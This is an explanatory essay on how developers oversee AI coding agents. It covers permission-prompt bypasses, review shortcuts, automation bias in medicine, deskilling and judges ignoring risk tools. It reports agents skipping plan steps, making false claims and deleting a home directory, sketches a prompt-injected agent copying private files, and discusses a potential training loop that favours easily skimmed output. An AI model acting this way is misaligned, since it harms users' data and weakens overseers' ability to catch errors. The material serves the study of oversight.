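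At Gusto, a business software company, permission prompts were making engineers more likely to bypass permissions entirely. Work that involved several code repositories stalled while the agent waited for access to folders. Chad Kunsman, an engineer in the company's cloud team, wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. Gusto adopted the automated check, and its own analysis found that about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. That figure doesn't measure how often the check was right to block.

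Nuro's case suggests that a company's tolerance for bypassing the check matters. When Nuro would not approve a full bypass, an engineer worked on a safer alternative. But both accounts are promotional, and Anthropic chose customers who were happy with its product, so an engineer who quietly turned the prompts off and left them off would not appear in either account.

Both engineers still check by hand in some situations. Zhou returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and Kunsman verifies every action when a session touches production systems. They seem to have objected more to the number of prompts than to reviewing itself.

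### Lost protection or a badly placed check?

A workaround removes whatever protection the check gave. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. A developer who saw the command in an approval prompt would have some chance of spotting the mistake, but one who had allowed all shell commands would never see it. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover. People tend to report disasters, so this figure is a poor guide to how often agents cause them.

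Workarounds also show where a check is badly placed. Koppel and colleagues give the example of waking a patient to scan a wristband before giving an intravenous drug. A nurse who skips that scan may have judged well. Developers who stop an agent from asking before every test run are probably right too, since they learn nothing new from the fiftieth request. In slides on agent permissions, UT Austin similarly tells students to set an agent's limits deliberately, once, "instead of clicking through prompts".

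Developers can be right that most prompts waste their time and still write a rule that also suppresses the few useful ones. Narrow rules are hard to write, which makes it tempting to use `Bash(*)`, a rule that approves every shell command. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule meant to limit downloads to one website fails if the agent adds an option or uses a different form of the address. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, described a tedious cycle of compiling lists of approved commands and then watching the software reject combinations of them.

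A broad rule does less harm if something else limits the agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) publishes its researchers' settings, which allow any shell command but also block web access and turn on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what commands can reach. The sandbox matters more than the list of forbidden commands, because a Python program can download a web page without using any of them.

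However, developers who loosen one check don't seem to make up for it with others. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities with their use of ten safeguards, and none of the 110 combinations showed a significant link. Users can also end up bypassing a sandbox. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes fitted the work badly, for example by blocking tests or builds that the developer needed. The software then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

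Old workarounds can also weaken a new check. A command that an existing Python rule had already approved would skip Anthropic's automated check, so the software ignores such rules while the check is on. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode.

An employer can at least learn more from an allow-rule than from a careless click, because the rule shows exactly which commands the developer no longer wanted to be asked about. If half a team has allowed Python, the employer could forbid the rule, but it would probably be better to find out which scripts people kept having to approve and let the agent run those in a working sandbox.

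## What reviewers look at and what they skip

Developers who switch off permission prompts usually still check the agent's work. They may read its plan, run the tests or skim the finished code. Each of these checks takes less time than following everything the agent does, but catches only some mistakes. Even a conscientious reviewer can therefore miss a whole class of errors that their chosen check can't reveal.

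### Where 17 developers put their effort

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, three researchers at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company. The researchers sorted what the interviewees did into four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** limiting the agent before it gets a task, for instance with a list of files it must never delete or a file of standing instructions.
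- **Joint planning:** drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces.
- **Live monitoring:** watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong.
- **Later review:** reading the changed code, running tests or trying out the new feature.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it live. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. When they noticed trouble during a run, they often did so through an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. One developer found that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

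Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes in a minute leaves little to watch. But long tasks don't seem to hold people's attention either. The 19 developers whom Park and colleagues observed treated waiting for an agent as a separate stage from monitoring it. Some planned the next task while they waited, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026, in which some developers said that a good plan let them leave agents running for days. In the first 30 threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring. Those counts reflect what enthusiasts like to discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

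Dhanorkar and colleagues describe shortcuts in detail only for later review, where they found four. Two of the researchers disagreed at first about whether these were risky habits or ways of coping, but eventually agreed to call them imperfect but necessary. Whether that description is fair depends on the task, since each shortcut is reliable under some conditions and fails badly under others.

### A plan the agent may not follow

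Several interviewees judged an agent's work by its plan. One of them looks at the plan, objects to anything that seems wrong, and doesn't care what the agent does in between. This saves time because a page of plain language is much quicker to read than a thousand changed lines of code. It also catches misunderstandings before the agent builds on them.

Reading only the plan works if the agent follows it and it covers everything that matters. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested the first condition on 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. Nothing forced the agents to follow it. One of the four models kept closely to the steps but added others, while two often left steps out or did them in the wrong order. In one run,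 the agent went straight from reading files to editing them and submitted a fix that didn't work. Someone who had read only the plan would have thought the agent had tested its work.

The agents also complied less with plans on a harder set of tasks, by 13% on average. Repeating the plan every five steps improved their success rates. These were fairly small or old models, so current agents probably skip fewer steps. But developers in the 2026 Reddit threads complained of agents that changed the criteria or added work partway through a task. Some of these developers used tools that repeated the goal with every prompt.

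A reviewer who compares the finished work with the plan will find many harmless differences. For example, GPT-5 mini, one of the models tested, often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs, where the description already showed what was wrong.

Standing instructions have a similar weakness. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 6,541 sets of changes made by agents with the instruction files in the same projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and ones they almost never followed. A developer who has seen an agent follow several instructions therefore has little reason to suspect that it ignores another.

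To see how the plan shortcut can fail, suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new database. The plan has three steps: copy the records, compare the number of records in both places, and delete the old ones. The comparison times out with an error, but the agent goes on to delete the old records, although a tenth of them were never copied. The plan the developer approved was safe only if the agent completed the comparison before deleting anything.

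One developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan can't capture everything he wants, and that the agent fills the gaps by guessing. He discovers the guesses only when he reviews the result.

### What a passing test leaves out

The second shortcut is to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One interviewee always asks the agent to run the tests and show the results, because they are easier to review than the code. Another imagined treating the code as a "complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the tests.

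This is reasonable if someone who understands the requirements has checked the tests, and if the tests cover both the new behaviour and whatever the change might break. At least one test should also fail before the change and pass after it, because otherwise a pass may have nothing to do with the agent's work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found that most of the tests accepted with these fixes also passed on the unfixed code.

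Running the right tests helps, but not enough to replace other checks. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which the tests an agent ran had passed, then ran hidden tests on the same code. When the agent had run the test file that the hidden tests belonged to, 72% of its fixes were correct, compared with 60% when it had run other project tests or only its own script. All the runs used one fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, so stronger agents may do better.

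Maintainers can find code unacceptable even when it is correct. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some of the AI's changes were just badly written, while others failed to solve the problem or broke something else. The rejection rate is probably lower for current agents working with a developer, because the agents in the study had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

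Some of what reviewers want can be turned into additional tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) did this for 303 tasks, using requirements that maintainers had raised in code review, such as compatibility with older software. Many fixes passed the ordinary tests but failed the additional ones. However, people can only test for requirements they know about. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how an agent can follow its instructions, pass every test and still break an unwritten rule.

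Suppose the staff of an online shop all know that a manager must approve refunds over $500, but nobody has written the rule down. A developer asks an agent to speed up refunds, and it writes code that sends all of them straight to the bank. The tests check that customers receive the right amount, so they pass. Only someone who knows the rule and looks at how the code handles large refunds will notice the problem.

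A reviewer can make the shortcut safer without reading all the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests two quick checks: whether a test the agent modified still compares the result with an expected value, and which part of the code the agent's new tests run. The study also found that developers working with agents were less likely than those working without them to update or delete existing tests. Old tests may therefore keep passing after the behaviour they describe is no longer wanted.

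Some developers let other agents do the reviewing. In one example from the Reddit threads, one agent writes the code and another criticises it until it finds nothing wrong. But an agent's approval alone is weak evidence that a change is correct. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams of agents had to review, approve and sign off their own changes. Of the runs that completed all these steps, only 36.7% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 27.1% with Opus 5.5 produced a correct change. Many of the failures were changes that couldn't be applied to the code, often because they included stray lines from the benchmark's own files. The reviewing agents had signed off on those changes too, but a developer would notice the problem immediately, so the figures exaggerate the danger.

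### One decisive error among twenty-five

Interviewees also skimmed. One checked that the agent hadn't overlooked any important files. Another looked over the names and inputs of new functions before submitting code, asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary, and compared its summary with its reasoning.

Skimming works for mistakes that are visible in the outline of a change, such as a missing file, an unnecessary function or an edit to an unrelated part of the project. It is much less useful for finding errors that look like the surrounding code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

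*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) suggests how hard such an error can be to find. It counted 4,741 false claims by agents in 188 failed attempts to fix or extend software, or about 25 per attempt. Only about one per attempt led directly to a defect. In one case, an agent had to restrict who could change a playlist. It assumed an existing permission check covered every kind of update, but the check covered only changes to the tracks, so other users could still overwrite the rest of a public playlist's details.

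A developer who skimmed the agent's explanation would see that a permission check existed and probably move on. To find the mistake, they would have to open the check and see what it protects. Examining a random fifth of the agent's claims would give a one-in-five chance of including the decisive one. An experienced developer can improve on those odds by starting with the permissions, where mistakes tend to be serious.

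Having a second model list the errors doesn't solve this. In one set, the model that assessed the claims flagged 17 of the 20 that had caused a defect, but with each one it also flagged about 26 that hadn't. The developer would then have to skim the list of errors instead of the agent's explanation.

### Trusting an agent with an unfamiliar language

The last shortcut is to trust the agent when the developer lacks the knowledge to check its work, often because there is no practical alternative. One interviewee had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

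Such trust makes sense when the agent probably knows more than the developer and a mistake would be obvious or do little harm. A developer who builds a prototype for a demonstration loses little if it breaks the next day. The agent may also write better code than the developer could in an unfamiliar language.

The shortcut fails when the code works in every situation the developer thinks to try. Suppose the Go feature handles several customers' requests at once and stores their details in one shared table. If two requests write to an ordinary Go table simultaneously, the program can crash. An experienced Go programmer would look for a lock that lets only one request write at a time. A newcomer who tests the feature with single requests will see it work, and rereading the code won't help if they don't know it needs a lock.

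One interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence in the answer when they agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Say that each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. But if the second repeats the first one's mistake half the time, both are wrong in

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

or 5% of cases. Agents whose developers trained them on much the same public code could easily share a misconception about Go, and the developer would take their agreement as confirmation.

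### Careful with code but not with commands

All four shortcuts concern the work an agent delivers, so none would reveal that it had opened a file of passwords while doing it. Wu and colleagues therefore asked developers separately how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools, and 64% often did so for at least one type.

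| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all code | 61% |
| Reviewed code less carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The small difference between careful and less careful code reviewers could easily be due to chance, but the survey doesn't show that the two groups behave alike. If 67% is right for the less careful group, the careful group's figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, given the study's margin of error. The measure is also broad enough to include a developer who lets the agent search the web freely but reads every other request, which may be sensible.

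Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code, less often approved four risky types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Alternatively, people who like to inspect details may do so everywhere.

The result for people who knew of incidents is more surprising, since one would expect them to be more careful. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did.

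These results don't show that learning about an incident makes people careless, because Wu and colleagues surveyed everyone only once and can't tell which came first. Some developers may know about an incident because they approved the command that caused it. Respondents also judged for themselves what counts as close review, and someone who has read about agents leaking passwords might call a ten-second look careless when others might call it careful. Still, the survey gives no evidence that warning people about risks is enough to make them read the prompts.

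Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't compensate with closer review or extra safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons between a development activity and a type of action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. This is an association between people's answers, and a trusting person may give agents more autonomy and less attention without one causing the other. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

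Developers do step in, mainly to keep the work on course. Sixty-five percent had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The gap must be partly because agents misunderstand tasks more often than they try to run such commands.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

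Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The same preference for correcting the agent's direction may help explain this gap, which is one argument for moving more of the review to plans. But prompts are far more numerous. At those rates, a session with one plan and 50 prompts would average 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected prompts, so most rejections would still happen at prompts.

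Experience also changes what people check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

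Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users target their oversight better, intervening when something needs attention instead of approving every step. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that these users had followed the work closely enough to see a problem. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, so the categories are approximate.

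The same figures have less flattering explanations. Once people have turned off the prompts, interrupting is their main way to stop the agent in the middle of a turn, so some interruptions may replace refusals at a prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions are unlikely to be typical of those who start, since they may have been more confident or more impatient from the beginning.

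Anthropic's data on other companies' agents give another reason for doubt. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and it considers both figures upper bounds. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, but a reviewer might be most useful on the harder tasks.

For the quality of the work, the favourable reading is quite plausible. A developer who ignores fifty file edits and stops the agent when it starts building the wrong feature has used their attention well. For dangerous actions, the evidence points more towards less oversight. Danger is not among the five common reasons for interrupting that Anthropic lists, although these cover only about two thirds of interruptions. Timing is a bigger problem, because a developer has several minutes to notice that an agent has misunderstood a task, but a command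 that deletes a folder can finish in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it.

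## Accepting output one cannot judge

Time to stop a command helps only if the reviewer can tell that the command is wrong. The developer who released a feature in an unfamiliar language had read every line but could not judge the code.

People who cannot judge a machine's output tend to go along with it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, traces the term to aviation research. The bias causes two kinds of error. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because the software suggests another. A reviewer may also miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

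Automation bias differs from inattention. In the review chain, inattention lowers P(examined), while deference to the machine lowers P(recognised). A break can help a tired reviewer, but it doesn't give a reviewer who lacks independent evidence any grounds for disagreeing. The two overlap, because people who expect the machine to find the problems may also look less carefully.

### Wrong advice and missing flags

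In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

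Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a larger experiment in which 220 physicians each judged eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant explained its advice by either drawing a box around the suspicious area or showing similar images from earlier cases.

| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | When it was wrong |
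|---|---|---|
| Box around the suspicious area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar images from earlier cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians also decided faster when they saw a box. But a box only shows which area the advice is about, and physicians still have to judge whether the advice is right.

Both experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, so the gaps combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice and don't show how much worse wrong advice is than none. Dratsch's simulated product was also wrong far more often than software in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

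A small eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, does include an unaided comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the fall may be smaller in normal work. The result still suggests that if software highlights the agent commands it classifies as dangerous, reviewers may become worse at noticing dangerous commands that it doesn't highlight.

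People defer to human advisers too. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So the problem may come from taking advice under uncertainty rather than from special faith in computers.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a tool they built that searches dermatology texts and answers questions with citations. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

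In 48 cases, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases, so they were not simply copying CORA. But the result depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|
| No passage supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one passage supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

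No passage could have supported a wrong answer, but a passage about the right disease or drug can appear to support one. The physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, so not opening the evidence doesn't explain the result. They may still have read quickly, since the session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to read a citation as supporting CORA's, in which case their doubt would partly explain the favourable reading rather than result from it.

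An agent's explanation of a command can have the same effect as a citation. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder and explains that it contains only temporary files. The reviewer reads both the command and the explanation carefully, sees that they fit together, and approves. But neither is evidence of what the folder contains, and the reviewer would have to open it to find out.

Training may not solve this. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received language-model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. The course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

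### How radiologists questioned the software

In these experiments, researchers controlled what the physicians saw. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) instead studied radiologists during their ordinary work at a large US teaching hospital. From January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

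The departments used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer, and assess bone age, which shows whether a child's skeleton is developing normally. Radiologists were supposed to form their own judgement before looking at the tool's result. In all three departments, the result differed from their judgement in most of the cases Lebovitz and colleagues observed, and it never came with an explanation. Radiologists often became less certain after seeing the result, even when the case had seemed simple.

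Only the lung radiologists regularly used these disagreements to revise their diagnoses. When the tool marked a spot they had not considered suspicious, they enlarged it, scrolled through the neighbouring layers of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. These methods, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", let the radiologists test a result without knowing how the software had produced it.

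Breast radiologists usually glanced at the area the tool had marked and dismissed it. "I blow so many things off," one of them said. The tool often marked harmless scars or calcium deposits, and each radiologist had over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes on average for each.

The bone-age radiologists had more time but little to examine beyond a single X-ray of the child's hand, which they compared with standard images in a textbook. The tool gave ages in years and months, while the textbook's images were a year apart. One radiologist estimated an age between 8 and 9, but the tool's result was close to 10. She looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, found no explanation for the difference and kept her estimate.

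Questioning the tool took the lung radiologists extra time, which one of them considered worthwhile. Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how much, but in the breast department, even one extra minute per patient would have added about an hour and forty minutes to a day with 100 patients. The researchers suggest that radiologists are more likely to question a tool when it can reduce their uncertainty, they have time, and they have other rich evidence to consult. The study can't show which of these matters most because it covered only three departments, which differed in several ways. It also lacked long-term patient outcomes, so it is unknown whether the lung radiologists' revised diagnoses were more accurate.

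The breast and bone-age radiologists mostly ignored the software, which is the opposite of automation bias. They had already reached a diagnosis and could report it without the tool. A person who reviews an agent's command usually has no answer of their own, and rejecting the command delays the work. A reviewer who can't test the agent's output is therefore more likely to accept it than to ignore it. Reviewers who can inspect the files and run the code are in a position like the lung radiologists'. A contractor who sees only a command and the agent's explanation has even less to work with than the bone-age radiologists, who had a textbook.

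### Losing practice

Reviewers may also become less able to judge a machine's work the longer they use it, because automation takes away the routine work that kept them in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that operators lose more of their skills and their sense of what is going on as a system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

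*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent test of this idea. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI to spot bowel polyps, but only on certain days. Researchers could therefore compare unassisted examinations from about the three months before AI was introduced with unassisted examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

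Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The six-point difference was unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) and remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Because this was an observational study, something other than AI may have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this heavier workload might explain the result. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had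 the largest falls, which can happen when unusually good results return to normal. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate, although chance could explain that difference. If a loss of unaided skill were the only cause, AI would probably have made up for more of it.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose their skill at finding polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI support made them less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, and may be easier to reverse.

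A later Norwegian trial fits this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. But the trial can't rule out a small decline, and it counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of confirmed adenomas.

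People who are still learning may have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane reports two years of fieldwork on how trainees learn traditional and robotic surgery. Senior surgeons need a trainee's hands-on help in open surgery but can control a robot's instruments alone from a console, so trainees got much less practice in robotic surgery. Only a minority became competent, partly by rehearsing on their own and by operating near the limits of their ability with little supervision. The study shows how a tool that helps the expert can take practice away from the person who is supposed to replace them. This is not a case of automation bias, because the robot did not advise anyone.

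AI does not always have this effect on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with and without AI and concluded that AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors. The result may differ from surgery because a trainee whose software marks a polyp still holds the instrument and sees what they might have missed. A junior developer who asks an agent for a finished feature gets less practice at doing the work and at noticing what they might have missed.

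### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that training could create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate agents by signals such as how rarely users object. Tired or deskilled reviewers approve more readily. If developers treat those approvals as signs of good work, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which give reviewers even less reason to think critically.

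The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using agents erodes the skills needed to review them | Mixed results from endoscopy; mostly self-reports for coding agents |
| Weaker reviewers approve more bad actions | Catch rates fell within a session in Anthropic's experiment, but that points to fading attention, not lost skill |
| Developers train agents on these approvals | Training on human feedback is common; Mitchell and colleagues don't show that clicks on permission prompts are part of it |
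| Training for approval makes problems harder to see | Users prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them; no comparable test with tired reviewers of agents |
| The resulting output weakens reviewers further | No direct test |

Mitchell and colleagues rightly call the loop "potential", since several of its parts exist but nobody has shown that they form a loop. One test they propose is to track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because a tired user may also ask for shorter answers.

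Their slogan also claims more than the evidence supports. The endoscopy studies are about people who had help with a task, and Beane's trainees had less of the task to do. None of them was overseeing an agent. A programmer who stops writing code may get worse at writing it, but someone who reads code critically all day is practising the skill that review requires. Oversight probably damages skills most when people approve things without examining them, since that gives them no practice in either writing or judging.

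Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they think weakens human feedback as a corrective. It would also weaken the loop they describe, because poor human approvals would have less influence on training.

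### When deference reduces error

Deferring to a machine can be the better choice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), two later trials found that AI did help physicians, but again physicians using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so physicians who override them may now lose even more accuracy.

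Whether deference helps depends on the cases where the two disagree. If a reviewer always adopts the machine's answer, their accuracy changes by

P(machine right, reviewer wrong) − P(machine wrong, reviewer right)

Accepting the machine's output over the reviewer's own judgment makes no difference to accuracy in cases where both are right or both are wrong. It produces a net gain whenever the machine is more accurate than the reviewer on the same set of cases.

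In the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues studied, CORA was right and the physician initially wrong 171 times, and the reverse was true 48 times. Copying CORA every time would have raised accuracy by (171 − 48) ÷ 736, or about 17 percentage points, to 87.5%. The physicians instead weighed the citations and decided for themselves, and reached only 82.6%.

Partial deference gives mixed results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which 9.1% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings changed from wrong to right and only 0.6% lost accuracy. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that experts switched to the AI's view in 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of those cases they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, so they would have done slightly better without the advice.

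The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Some radiologists with AI support may well have followed wrong advice at times, but as a group they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support.

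But comparing accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, so, like the auditor's agreement score, it can favour a reviewer who approves everything. Suppose one agent command in 1,000 is harmful, and a careful reviewer stops half of the harmful commands but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. This reviewer makes about ten times as many mistakes as one who approves everything, but is still worth having if a harmful command does more than about 20 times as much damage as a needless refusal. A needless refusal may waste a few minutes, while losing a customer database does far more than 20 times that damage.

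Reviewers also need to know whether the machine is more accurate than they are, which they can rarely tell from individual cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study which found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice how often the model was wrong.

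An agent's good average performance can also make it harder to notice when deferring to it is dangerous. An agent may handle ordinary work more reliably than its reviewer, then read a web page with hidden malicious instructions and start running commands to copy private files. Its earlier record is of little use in judging those commands. A reviewer who knows that the task never required sending files anywhere has an independent reason to refuse, even if the agent is the better programmer.

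## Overriding and ignoring the algorithm

Many people who work with algorithms don't passively approve their output. Judges have left risk assessments unread, and child welfare workers have overruled scores that researchers later found to be miscalculated. Ignoring or overruling an algorithm isn't always good oversight, though, because a judge who never reads a recommendation can't catch its mistakes.

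### Recommendations that judges never read

In *Algorithms in practice*, Angèle Christin (2017) compared how web journalists and legal professionals in criminal courts used algorithms. In both settings, Christin found a gap between the algorithms' intended and actual effects, and called it "decoupling". Both groups limited the algorithms' influence on their work in similar ways, by dragging their feet, gaming the system and criticising it openly. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), the prosecutors and judges in Christin's research felt threatened because the software could be used to monitor them and narrow their discretion.

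In July 2020 Pennsylvania's courts introduced a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reconviction from facts such as age and criminal record. Judges don't see the score, but if the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows the words "Additional Information", a recommendation that the judge order a background report before sentencing. Of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed, only two said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Another judge couldn't believe that the county was using such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

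Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk assessment than most. The state sentencing commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

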